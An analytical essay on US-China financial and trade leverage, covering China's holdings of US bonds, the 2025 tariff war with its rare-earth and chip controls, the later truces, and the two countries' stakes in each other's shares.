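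China disposed of about $290 billion of Agency bonds after the end of 2008, close to the size of the $300 billion Treasury sale whose effects economists estimated as anywhere from harmless to catastrophic. The mortgage market survived, Agency bonds eventually rallied, and Fannie and Freddie remained central to American housing finance without much help from foreign central banks. The comparison isn't exact, because China put much of the money into Treasuries, so the episode didn't test what would happen if it left the dollar. But it shows that the Federal Reserve could replace China as a buyer in a market where the Treasury secretary had been terrified of losing Chinese money.

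It also shows how a creditor can end its exposure to a debtor. Paulson had promised that China would not lose money, and by keeping that promise Washington also made it possible for China to exit. The Federal Reserve bought Agency bonds, which let China sell its own without driving down the price.

### An arms sale during the crisis

In October 2008, Washington announced a $6.5 billion arms sale to Taiwan despite Beijing's strong opposition. US banks were in crisis, and McCormick flew to Beijing that same month to calm Washington's creditors. China responded to the sale by suspending military exchanges and talks on nonproliferation, according to Pacific Forum. It left its US bonds out of the dispute, at least officially.

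At the end of the meeting on 9 October, Liu said that the arms sale made it harder for his government to explain its "supporting policies" to the Chinese public, and he cited an internet discussion forum as evidence of public opinion. AFP's *Cables show China used debt holdings to press US* (2011) treats this as a senior official linking Chinese investment to Taiwan. He did link them, but he was describing an inconvenience for his own government. He had just told the Americans that SAFE's policy on Agency bonds was unchanged, and he did not ask them to do anything about the arms sale.

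This may have been the quiet financial pressure that Setser had warned of that September. If it was, it failed to stop the United States from announcing the sale, even though the country has rarely needed foreign lenders more than it did that month.

### CNOOC and the "nuclear option"

The earlier quarrels were milder. In 2005 CNOOC, a Chinese state-controlled oil company, offered $18.5 billion for the American oil company Unocal, then withdrew because of opposition in Congress. Beijing wanted foreign oil, so Congress had effectively blocked part of its energy policy. Setser found in a 2007 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that China had responded by buying even more American bonds.

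China's exchange-rate policy explains its continued dollar purchases better than fear does. The central bank was buying whatever dollars came in through trade and investment, and the CNOOC affair did not reduce that inflow, so the purchases could continue without anyone in Beijing deciding to overlook the affair. The debt had not stopped Congress from offending China.

In August 2007 China appeared to make an open threat. The Senate was considering a bill to push China into letting the renminbi rise, partly by making it easier for American companies to seek protection from Chinese imports. On 8 August London's *Daily Telegraph* reported that China was threatening a "nuclear option" of dollar sales. The article relied on two economists. Xia Bin, of a government research center, had said that China's reserves should be a "bargaining chip". He Fan, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences,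 had written that if the renminbi rose dramatically, the central bank would have to sell dollars, which "might lead to a mass depreciation of the dollar".

US officials reacted with irritation. President Bush said it would be "foolhardy" for China to attack the dollar, though he doubted that the report came from China's leaders (AFP, 2007). Paulson called the idea "absurd", according to the South China Morning Post's *Treasury sell-down report denied*. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate's finance committee, wrote to the Chinese ambassador to ask whether this was official policy. In a statement that day, he warned that threats would only harden people's views and would not stop the United States from acting (Grassley, 2007, *Chinese officials’ comments on currency*).

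He Fan and central bank officials soon disavowed the threat. He Fan told American diplomats that the newspaper had never interviewed him, that he had written his article months earlier, and that no Chinese official had ever threatened to use the reserves as a political weapon. U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Reassurance On Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2007) adds that a deputy governor of the central bank had already told McCormick that Xia's remarks were not government policy. An unnamed central bank official then said through the state news agency that dollar assets were an important part of China's reserves.

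He Fan's article was a prediction about exchange rates, which the embassy doubted. The embassy pointed out that a central bank that cares less about its exchange rate can buy fewer dollars without selling any it already has. Xia's remark was closer to a threat, but he did not manage the reserves.

Carrying out such a threat would also have been self-defeating. The Senate wanted the renminbi to rise against the dollar, and Setser wrote that if China stopped buying dollars, the renminbi could rise and the United States would "in some sense" get what it wanted. Chinese exporters already facing new American trade barriers would then also have to raise their dollar prices, unless China kept the renminbi down and put its new money into euros.

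The Senate bill never became law, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked, because Bush and Paulson had opposed the bill before the threat was made. Paulson said that trade sanctions could set off a worldwide cycle of protectionism, a concern that would have applied even to a trading partner that owned no American bonds.

### A general's call to sell bonds

In January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of new arms sales to Taiwan. Major General Luo Yuan told a Chinese magazine that China could punish the United States by "dumping some U.S. government bonds". This was a clearer threat than any made in 2007, and Luo tied it to Taiwan, the one issue over which many people thought China might accept heavy losses.

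The sale went ahead. The administration had been under pressure to approve it for more than six months, which left plenty of time for Beijing to issue warnings and for Washington to reconsider. Paal (2010), in *China*, judged that Beijing meant to respond "within well-worn channels of official protest", though Beijing was slightly more explicit than before about what those channels were. Drezner found it "convenient" that threats to dump dollars always came from officials with no influence over China's foreign economic policy. As a general, Luo fits that description.

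The monthly TIC data that spring left out China's purchases through London, so anyone who trusted them would have thought China was carrying out his idea. If American officials had backed down over Taiwan that year, the data would have provided a convincing but wrong explanation.

SAFE rejected the military language. Asked whether it would ever use the reserves as a "nuclear weapon", it said in a published answer quoted by The Daily Star that any change in its Treasury holdings was "a normal investment operation".

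The evidence of Chinese restraint is almost entirely about the bonds themselves. China did not use them as a weapon in its disputes over CNOOC, trade legislation or Taiwan, but it showed its anger in other ways, by cutting off military talks and, in 2010, vaguely threatening American companies such as Boeing. Owning a trillion dollars of American debt did not make it noticeably more accommodating on the issues it cared about. Since the people who called for a sale had no authority to order one, there is little sign that China's leaders ever came close to selling.

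### Getting tough with "America's banker"

American politicians worried publicly that the debt limited what they could do. In February 2007, Senator Hillary Clinton wrote to Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke about foreigners' ownership of nearly half of all public debt. Her office's *Senator Clinton Calls for Action to Address Economic Vulnerability* (2007) put foreign holdings at more than $2.2 trillion, with China and Japan together holding almost $1 trillion.

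Setser's 2024 paper quotes Hillary Clinton as asking, "How can the US enforce its trade law against its banker?", and cites a campaign press release from 30 April 2008. The release, *Hillary Clinton's Trade Agenda Making Trade Work for Indiana Workers and Families* (2008), does not contain that question. It states instead that President Bush "has allowed China to become America's banker", and that this makes it harder to push back against unfair trade. Clinton's campaign had used the same sentence two weeks earlier in *Hillary Clinton Calls For Stepped Up Enforcement Of Trade Laws* (2008).

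Clinton asked a similar question a year later, as secretary of state, over lunch in Washington with Kevin Rudd, the Australian prime minister. The State Department's *Secretary Clinton's March 24, 2009 Conversation with Australian Prime Minister Kevin Rudd* (2009) records that while they were discussing China's rise, she asked, "How do you deal toughly with your banker?" She was speaking privately to an ally, so this is fairly good evidence that she was worried.

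Clinton's worry about the debt is poor evidence that it changed what she did. As a candidate in 2008, she used the debt as an argument for confronting China, in press releases that called China America's banker and promised to get tougher with it. She said she would consider a 27.5% tariff on all Chinese goods and a pause in American bank loans to China. She also wanted to revive a special safeguard against sudden increases in Chinese imports, which Bush had refused to use every time the US trade commission recommended it.

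The Obama administration did use the safeguard, imposing tariffs on Chinese tires in September 2009. The federal deficit was then at a record, and China was the largest foreign buyer of the bonds that financed it. The New Republic's *Peking Over Our Shoulder* suggests the decision "must have been more than a little fraught". Even so, Obama was tougher on this point than Bush had been when the United States owed China much less.

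The same article describes how hard American officials worked to keep their creditor happy. At talks in Washington in July 2009, Chinese officials questioned Peter Orszag, the White House budget director, about health care reform because they thought medical costs might eventually bankrupt the US government. Orszag gave them a presentation on the deficit, and Bernanke explained how the Federal Reserve would prevent inflation. The joint statement included an American commitment to control health care costs and reduce the deficit by 2013. Obama already wanted to do both, though the commitment sounds like a borrower accepting conditions on a loan. Geithner, his Treasury secretary, said his approach was to persuade the Chinese that Americans cared more about the deficit than the Chinese did.

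Another apparent favor is doubtful. In June 2009 the head of China's sovereign wealth fund asked Geithner to help speed up the Federal Reserve's approval of an investment in Morgan Stanley, and the fund announced the $1.2 billion purchase the next day. But a Federal Reserve spokesperson told the reporters who had obtained the cables that nobody had applied for the relevant exemption, so there may have been no approval to speed up.

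Drezner looked for real concessions and found very few. He told a congressional advisory commission in February 2010 that China's financial power had, at most, softened American language on human rights and delayed a meeting between Obama and the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. Obama postponed the meeting before his first visit to Beijing, in November 2009, and held it the following February. These changes also have other explanations. The administration wanted China's help with climate change, Iran and North Korea, and a president about to visit a country often avoids insulting his hosts. Drezner doesn't show that Obama would have behaved differently if China had been as important but held no American bonds.

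American officials changed their tone and put a lot of time into reassuring Beijing, and in 2008 they clearly feared that China would sell its American bonds. But no episode before 2018 shows them giving up something important because of that fear. Officials might have dropped some ideas out of fear without leaving a record, but the tire tariffs and two arms sales went ahead while the United States was borrowing heavily, when fear of the bond market should have been strongest.

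### The tariffs of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 and 2019 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of up to 25% on about $370 billion of Chinese imports a year, a step the Senate had only talked about in 2007. According to Setser, fear of Chinese bond sales did not constrain him.

Trump's indifference to the debt in 2018 is the strongest piece of evidence against the idea that the debt protected China from American hostility, but it came late. Chinese lending to the United States had slowed after 2014, so Beijing had much less new money to withhold than in 2007. The Federal Reserve had also shown several times that it could buy more bonds than China could sell. Trump's indifference was therefore reasonable, but that doesn't mean Paulson was foolish to worry ten years earlier, before the Federal Reserve had shown this.

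China retaliated with tariffs on American goods. Its recorded Treasury holdings fell less than 10%, from about $1.18 trillion at the end of 2017 to about $1.07 trillion at the end of 2019, far too slowly to disrupt the bond market. Beijing may have avoided a large sale because it feared the losses, or because it expected a sale to accomplish nothing. It could also hurt American farmers by taxing soybeans, at much less risk to its own savings.

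## The 2025 trade war: bonds compared with rare earths and chips

In the 2025 trade war, Beijing had two kinds of leverage over the United States. It still held more than $750 billion in recorded Treasuries, and Chinese refineries processed about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, jet engines and missiles. China restricted rare earth exports two days after President Trump announced his largest tariffs but, as far as anyone can tell, did not use its Treasuries as leverage.

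### The April tariffs and the bond market

By early March Trump had imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On 2 April, which he called "Liberation Day", he announced tariffs on most of the world, including another 34% on China. China responded on 4 April with a 34% tariff on all American goods and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Within about a week, both governments had raised their new tariffs to 125%, bringing the American total to 145%, according to *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026).

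American shares fell immediately. Investors first bought Treasuries, and the ten-year yield dropped to 3.86% on 4 April. They then began to sell, and by the morning of 9 April the yield had reached 4.5%, according to Tully (2025), in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'*. Perli (2025), who manages the Federal Reserve's securities portfolio, puts the rise in longer-term yields at only about 30 basis points in *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions*, because he measures from 2 April, before the initial drop. The dollar fell too, so foreigners who owned American shares and bonds also lost on the currency.

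Later on 9 April Trump paused the new tariffs for 90 days for every country except China, leaving a general tariff of 10%. He told reporters that people had been "getting yippy" (Salon, 2025) and said of the bond market, "I was watching it" (Value the Markets' *Trump limits tariffs on most nations for 90 days*). Two days later, the Harvard economist Jeremy Stein and a co-author wrote that there could be "little doubt" that worries about the bond market had driven the pause (Stein, 2025).

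On the day Trump backed down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that panic in the bond market had pushed him to do so (McKenna, 2025, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denies bond market panic pushed Trump into backing down*). Trump later told Time magazine, "I wasn't worried" (Fox Business, *Trump 'wasn't worried' about the bond market tsunami*).

Trump's first remarks are more believable than the denials, since a government that admits to fearing the bond market weakens its position in later negotiations. The timing also fits, because shares had been falling for days without changing his mind, and he acted only after yields had jumped. Share prices must have worried him somewhat, but the bond market probably made the pause urgent.

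If the bond sell-off prompted Trump's tariff pause, investors changed a major American policy in under a week, a larger effect than China's holdings visibly had between 2005 and 2019. But China did not benefit. Trump raised its tariff to 125% while he paused the higher tariffs on other countries, even though China was the third-largest recorded foreign holder of Treasuries.

### Who sold Treasuries in April

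Some investors suspected that Beijing was behind the fall in bond prices, or soon would be. Rob Arnott, the chairman of an investment firm, told Tully, "I think the Chinese government has read The Art of War."

Official figures suggest that private investors did the selling. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for April* (2025), private foreign investors sold a net $46.8 billion of Treasury bonds and notes that month, after buying $82.4 billion in March. Foreign governments and central banks bought a net $6.0 billion of bonds and notes and reduced their short-term bills by $5.9 billion, so their net purchases were close to zero.

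China's recorded holdings of US Treasuries fell by $8.2 billion to $757 billion, while Belgium's rose by $8.9 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). If China owns the bonds added in Belgium through a custodian there, it sold nothing on balance. Even if it owns none of them, its recorded holdings fell by only about 1%.

These figures can't rule out a hidden sale. A central bank that sells through a private dealer abroad can show up in the data as a private seller, and a monthly total would miss bonds that China sold in the second week of April and bought back by the end of the month. Fortune (2025) reported that the Treasuries and other assets that foreign official institutions keep at the New York Fed fell by $48 billion between late March and mid-June. But more than 200 institutions keep assets there, and $17 billion of the fall came in a single week in June, long after the pause.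 Some institutions may also have moved bonds to another custodian without selling them.

Selling by leveraged funds better explains the jump in yields. Many had borrowed money to buy long-term Treasuries and hedged them with interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed payments for floating ones. They were betting that Treasury yields would fall relative to swap rates, partly because they expected looser regulation to let banks buy more Treasuries. After the tariff announcement, Treasury yields rose relative to swap rates instead. Perli thinks the funds sold their Treasuries quickly to limit their losses, which pushed yields up further. The $46.8 billion may include some of this selling, because the Treasury counts hedge funds registered in the Cayman Islands as foreign private investors.

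Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese financial news service, also found little evidence of large foreign sales and blamed hedge funds, but for a different trade, the "basis trade", in which funds buy Treasuries with borrowed money and sell Treasury futures to profit from small differences in price. Perli, who had better data, found no evidence that funds had abandoned this trade in April. Funds had about $1 trillion in such positions, by one rough measure, so yields might have risen much further if they had abandoned it.

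The dollar's fall has a separate explanation. An Asian insurer that owns $100 million of American bonds and fears a weaker dollar can keep the bonds and sign a contract to sell $100 million at a fixed exchange rate in three months. The bank on the other side will usually sell dollars right away to protect itself, so the dollar falls even though the insurer still owns every bond. Shin, Wooldridge and Xia (2025), in *US dollar's slide in April 2025*, think this kind of hedging caused much of the fall. The dollar fell most during Asian trading hours, which could have looked like a Chinese attack. But they found that sales of Treasuries did not accompany the dollar's decline, according to Central Banking's *FX hedging behind April's dollar slide*.

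Bessent said on 14 April that he had "no evidence that it's sovereigns" (Bloomberg's *Bessent says Treasury has big toolkit if needed for bonds*). He would probably have said so anyway to calm the market, but figures published two months later support him.

It matters who was selling, because a government that sells bonds to apply pressure can offer to stop in return for a concession. Nobody could have made that deal with the thousands of frightened investors who sold because of the tariffs themselves. Their selling limited how far Trump could go against the whole world at once, but it did not protect any particular lender.

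China might still have benefited from American suspicion, the kind of quiet pressure Setser warned about in 2008. But the administration raised tariffs on China when the bond market was weakest. According to Benzinga, Bessent also said he was sure the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would respond together if a rival tried to use the bond market as a weapon.

Zhang Ming made an exception in 2007 for a "serious dispute", and a 145% tariff surely counts as one. China's apparent decision not to sell bonds in April 2025 is therefore more informative than the years of calm before it. It still doesn't show that fear of losses held China back, because by then China had a more effective way to retaliate.

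### Rare earths and chips

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country dominates and others cannot soon replace. China mines more than 60% of the world's rare earths, but its dominance of refining matters more, because even ore from other countries mostly goes to Chinese refineries. Beijing can therefore restrict much of the world's supply by limiting exports.

The seven elements that China put under license in April 2025 include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles (Global Rift, 2026, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*). Another is yttrium, which manufacturers use in jet engines. American aerospace companies still depended on Chinese yttrium in summer 2026, and a rise in shipments that July gave them some relief (Smith, 2026, *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace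 sector*).

Washington's chokepoint is in advanced chips. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, make almost all the software used to design modern chips. Because nearly every chip depends on American software or equipment at some stage, Washington claims the right to control even chips made in foreign factories. Natalucci and Rebucci report that China is probably still five to ten years from producing equivalent software or the machines that print the most advanced chips.

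Officials began to back down in Geneva on 11 May, when the United States agreed to cut its 125% tariff to 10% for 90 days. Rare earths don't fully explain the cut, because tariffs that high nearly banned trade and both countries had good reason to lower them anyway. The American concessions on technology over the next three months are harder to explain that way. Washington eased its restrictions on chip design software, and in August it let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. China kept its rare earth licensing in force throughout, and American manufacturers still faced disruptions.

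On 29 September the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. Washington already restricted exports to a list of foreign companies, but some of them, such as the Chinese technology firm Huawei, had been getting American technology through subsidiaries that were not on the list. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies.

China replied ten days later, on 9 October, with its broadest export controls so far. It restricted five more rare earths, along with some refining technology, battery materials and graphite. The controls also covered products that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips.

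Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Over the next ten days, China suspended the October controls until November 2026, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period, and both extended the tariff truce for a year. But China's April licensing requirements stayed in force.

On export controls, China came out ahead. Washington gave up a rule it had wanted for some time, while Beijing gave up measures it had introduced three weeks earlier. Beijing also kept its earlier controls, which were already hurting American manufacturers. China made other promises, including large purchases of soybeans, so the deal as a whole was more even. With rare earths, China got Washington to reverse a policy. Drezner had argued that China's credit could rarely do this, though it could help China resist American demands.

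### What followed the Busan truce

When the truce ran out in November 2026, the two governments extended it by two months. Their leaders had met twice by then without settling the underlying disputes.

The first summit, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, led to a Board of Trade to manage commerce between the two countries, but the board did not meet until 13 November. That summit and a second, in Washington in September, also produced a plan to lower tariffs and a promise to communicate better about the risks of AI, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Ng puts the tariff plan at $30 billion. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) puts it at $60 billion, presumably counting both countries' cuts, and says the two countries had yet to finalize it. Neither summit repealed the rare earth or chip controls.

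Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, saying he wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) adds that he thought China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but not buying enough other farm goods.

On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that Washington likewise extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China also warned that it might adjust its own tariffs. American courts had struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under the 1977 emergency powers act, which also lets presidents freeze foreign assets, and he planned to replace them using a different trade law.

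Both governments took new hostile steps during the truce. In June 2026 Washington added to its list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military, and two weeks later China restricted exports to ten American firms. On 16 November the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it feared they would end up in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes further limits on sales to outside data centers in countries under an American arms embargo. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

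Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". But they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

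### Does mutual vulnerability explain the truce?

Natalucci and Rebucci think the two countries are now in an economic version of the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, in which each can disrupt the other's economy. They argue that China's control of rare earths and America's control of chips now stop either government from pushing for a complete break. They expect several years of "unstable stability", in which quarrels flare up and end with both sides backing off.

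They compare this theory with the older view that only Washington had serious leverage. The two views make different predictions.

| Subject | If only the United States has leverage | If each can badly hurt the other |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Washington escalates and Beijing gives way | Both escalate, with comparable force |
| How disputes end | China's retaliation stays symbolic | Both stand down but keep their legal powers |
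| What companies talk about | Only American restrictions | Chinese restrictions too |

Their evidence for the first two predictions is the order of events in 2025. For the third, they counted how often companies mentioned each country's export restrictions in earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. American technology restrictions dominated from 2019 to late 2024. Mentions of Chinese rare earth restrictions then rose quickly, and by the end of 2025 the two shares were less than ten percentage points apart.

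This is convincing evidence against the view that only Washington had leverage, but much weaker evidence that fear restrained the two governments. Governments in ordinary bargaining also answer tariffs with tariffs, agree to truces and keep their legal powers for the next round. They may introduce a restriction mainly to have something to trade away. The earnings calls show that companies were worried about Chinese controls, but they would have worried under either explanation. The October exchange is also not a very demanding test of the theory, because the theory appeared the following year.

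What a government received for dropping a measure helps tell the explanations apart. A bargainer wants something in return, while a frightened government may drop a measure just to avoid provoking its rival. Most of the record looks like bargaining, including the soybeans, the matching suspensions and Bessent's hope for a bigger deal. At least one decision may be an exception. Soon after Busan, according to Natalucci and Rebucci, Washington dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies. They mention nothing that China gave in exchange, though Washington may have been protecting the deal it had just made.

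The Affiliates Rule is hard for the theory to explain. By September 2025 American manufacturers had faced China's licensing for almost six months, so Washington knew what Beijing could do, but it published the rule anyway. Deterrence failed, and the United States retreated only after China retaliated. This better fits Gartzke and colleagues' explanation of wars as misjudgments of an opponent. The chip rule of November 2026 suggests that the lesson was limited. Natalucci and Rebucci do expect "low-intensity competition" to continue, but this makes their theory hard to disprove with anything short of a complete break.

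The two explanations could both be partly right. Each country can now harm the other enough that a complete break would be very damaging to both, and short of a break they bargain over everything else.

Natalucci and Rebucci also claim that a financial version of this balance "has existed for some time". They say Washington can cut companies and banks off from the dollar, and China can answer with its Treasury holdings and its power to regulate American businesses in China. They offer no comparable test of this claim, and the predictions they use for trade fit bonds poorly. China retaliated with rare earths and tariffs in April 2025 but made no visible sale of Treasuries, and it had no bond sales to suspend at Busan. Between May and October, China's recorded Treasury holdings fell by $45 billion in U.S. Treasury Department data, but Belgium's rose by $50 billion.

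Washington held back too. It didn't cut China's largest banks off from the dollar or carry out threats to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. A defender of the financial version could cite this restraint, but cutting off such large banks would have disrupted American trade and finance even if China had owned no Treasuries. Rebucci may also take the bonds more seriously than most economists do because his estimate, with Ahmed, of the damage from a foreign sale is at the top of the range.

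### Why bonds are easier to replace than magnets

Setser's explanation for the difference is simpler. In *China's $735B Trade Surplus + How Beijing Masks Its Holdings*, an interview with Patterson and Mallaby, he pointed out that the Federal Reserve can buy Treasuries and Agency bonds but "cannot buy or create rare earths". It therefore cannot protect American factories from a shortage of magnets.

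Suppose a carmaker needs $100 of Chinese magnets to finish a $40,000 car. If the magnets don't arrive and nobody else can supply them, it can't sell the car. If a Chinese lender refuses to lend the same company $100, the company can borrow from someone else and pay perhaps an extra dollar a year in interest. Higher interest rates attract new lenders within days, whereas the refineries that higher magnet prices encourage companies to build take years.

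Export licenses are also easier to use than a bond sale, which affects anyone who borrows in dollars. Officials can approve one shipment and delay another, which lets them punish a missile manufacturer while supplying a hospital, and they can ease the pressure as soon as they get what they want.

Washington could also freeze China's Treasuries before China sold them, but it can't take away China's rare-earth leverage in advance, because the refineries are in China. Natalucci and Rebucci call rare earths a "second-strike capability", and this part of their nuclear comparison fits rare earths much better than bonds.

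| | Treasuries | Rare earths | Advanced chips and design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could withhold them | China, as a lender | China, as a refiner | The United States and its allies |
| How the other side could replace them | Other investors, or the Federal Reserve within days | New refineries, in five years or more | Chinese technology, in perhaps five to ten years |
| Could the other side block their use first? | Yes, by freezing the bonds | No | No |
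| Use in 2025 | No visible sale | Licensing in April, wider controls in October | Affiliates Rule in September, then suspended |

The restraint may not last, because both countries are trying to end the dependence behind it. Each time Beijing withholds rare earths, American companies have more reason to pay for refineries outside China, and American chip controls give China more reason to invest in its own chipmakers. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that the balance could break down if either country succeeds. They estimate that both efforts will take at least five years, but don't say which will succeed first. If the United States could make its own magnets while China still needed American chip technology, Washington would have much less reason to hold back. The same would be true of Beijing if Chinese chipmakers caught up first.

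The transition could be dangerous even before then, because a government that expects to lose its leverage in two years has a reason to use it now, or at least to slow its rival down. China's June 2026 list of ten American firms included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to build a supply chain outside China. SMM's *China Hits Back* judged the measure largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but said it could delay American rare earth projects and raise their costs.

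## American shares in Chinese companies and Chinese listings in New York

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, whatever they turn out to be, so shareholdings are a closer precedent than Treasuries for giving a rival state a stake in an AI company. American and Chinese investors each own hundreds of billions of dollars of the other country's shares, but the official statistics miss most of what the Americans own.

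### How much each country owns

At the end of 2025, Americans held $318 billion of mainland Chinese securities, about $300 billion of it in shares and only $17 billion in bonds, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). They held another $119 billion of securities in Hong Kong. The mainland total had grown by a third during the trade war, from $240 billion a year earlier. FRED's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Equity Securities* (2026) puts the mainland shares alone at $347 billion in June 2026. Mainland investors held $344 billion of American shares in June 2025, just over a quarter of the $1,279 billion of American securities that the U.S. Treasury recorded for them.

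The two shareholdings look roughly equal, but the Treasury counts a share under the country where its issuer is incorporated. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities* (2025) acknowledges that much of the Chinese stock Americans own is counted under the Cayman Islands. Adding the Cayman total to China's would not correct this, because the $2.5 trillion of Cayman shares that Americans own includes hedge funds and companies with no connection to China.

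Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2025 that American institutions held about $830 billion of Chinese shares in New York, Hong Kong and the mainland (Fortune, 2025). That is more than twice China's recorded holding of American shares. About $250 billion of the $830 billion was in American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that trade in New York and represent shares in a foreign company.

Researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the University of Chicago had earlier estimated, using data for 2018 to 2020, that 11% of Americans' foreign stocks and bonds were in China, according to Cayman Compass. That share would have been worth about $1.6 trillion at the end of 2020, more than five times the official figure for the mainland. Chinese technology shares were then close to their peak, which probably explains much of the gap between this higher estimate and Goldman's.

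The three main American exchanges listed 286 Chinese companies in March 2025, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025). The commission, which advises Congress, updates the list periodically, and the table also draws on its versions for October 2020, September 2022 and January 2023.

| Date | Chinese companies on US exchanges | Total market value ($bn) |
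|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 217 | 2,200 |
| June 2022 | 261 | 1,400 |
| September 2022 | 262 | 776 |
| January 2023 | 252 | 1,030 |
| Start of 2024 | 265 | 848 |
| March 2025 | 286 | 1,100 |

These are the values of whole companies, including the shares that founders and the Chinese state own, so they greatly overstate what Americans have at risk. The number of companies rose by about a third while their total value halved. Share prices fell, several giant state companies left, and the newcomers were mostly tiny. The 48 companies that listed between January 2024 and March 2025 raised an average of $44 million.

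### What an American shareholder owns

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in industries Beijing considers strategic, including technology. *China in Tax Havens* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies get around this. The founders keep all the shares of the business in China and set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands, which sells its own shares in New York. Contracts with the Chinese business and its owners give the shell control of the business and a claim on its profits.

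None of these contracts is a share, but international accounting standards let the shell report the Chinese business as part of its own group. The business tells Chinese regulators that Chinese residents own all of it. Lawyers call this arrangement a variable interest entity, or VIE.

An American who buys such a stock owns part of a Cayman company that holds a set of contracts. If Chinese courts refused to enforce the contracts, the American would still own the shares, but the Cayman company might have no claim on the business. In a 2022 bill, US senators from both parties warned that these investors have "no equity or direct ownership interest" and lack legal recourse. Jianzhi Education, which listed on Nasdaq that October, told investors that Beijing might find that its contracts violated the limits on foreign investment.

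The structure dates from the American listing of Sina, a Chinese internet company, in 2000. According to The Wire China (2021), Chinese officials did not intervene, and other startups took this as tacit approval and copied the structure. Clayton and colleagues calculate that by the end of 2020, about 70% of foreign funds' investment in Chinese shares went through tax havens.

Beijing therefore has a power over American shareholders that resembles Washington's power to freeze Treasuries. It may even be easier to use, since Beijing could present it as enforcing a long-standing law. Within China, using it would mainly hurt technology companies, which would struggle to raise money abroad again, and the founders whose fortunes are in the same Cayman shells.

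So far Beijing has preferred to tighten its control over new listings. Since the end of 2021 it has essentially required companies that use VIEs to get approval before listing abroad. Li (2026) reports in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that closer scrutiny of foreign capital is forcing more companies to unwind their offshore ownership structures altogether.

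### Goldman Sachs and Blackstone

Two purchases in the 2000s gave each country a much more visible stake in the other's financial industry. In 2006 Goldman Sachs paid $2.6 billion for about 5% of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), a state-controlled bank. The Chinese government was preparing its big banks to sell shares to the public and wanted well-known foreign investors to vouch for them. When ICBC's shares rose after its listing that October, critics in China complained that the state had sold its banks to foreigners too cheaply. Goldman sold its last ICBC shares in 2013, after making a large profit.

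Paulson was running Goldman when it bought its stake in ICBC, but the stake can't explain the sensitivity to Chinese concerns that Setser sees in Paulson's handling of the 2008 crisis. Paulson had to sell his Goldman shares when he became Treasury secretary later in 2006, so he no longer stood to lose if ICBC did badly. He did keep his relationships with Chinese officials. The theory that each country held the other hostage leaves out such relationships, which may have been the more useful benefit of cross-investment.

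In May 2007 the Chinese government agreed to pay $3 billion for just under 10% of Blackstone, an American private equity firm, on behalf of the sovereign wealth fund that became China Investment Corporation. It accepted non-voting shares, which made objections in Washington less likely. Blackstone's shares then fell by 40%, a paper loss of about $1.2 billion, and the fund's officials faced considerable criticism at home, according to Drezner.

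A 10% fall in the dollar would have cost China about a hundred times as much on the American securities it held in mid-2008 as it lost on its Blackstone stake. But anyone in China could look up Blackstone's share price, while losses on the reserves were harder to see. Drezner adds that China's leaders already had trouble explaining why a country with so much poverty was investing trillions in rich ones. A small stake in a famous company can evidently cause more political trouble than a huge portfolio of bonds. The criticism fell on the officials who had bought the shares, so they had a reason to avoid another embarrassing investment, but Beijing had little reason to treat Washington more gently.

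### The audit dispute

The longest dispute over Chinese listings was about accounting. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. China, citing state secrets, would not give the board's inspectors full access to audit papers. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row.

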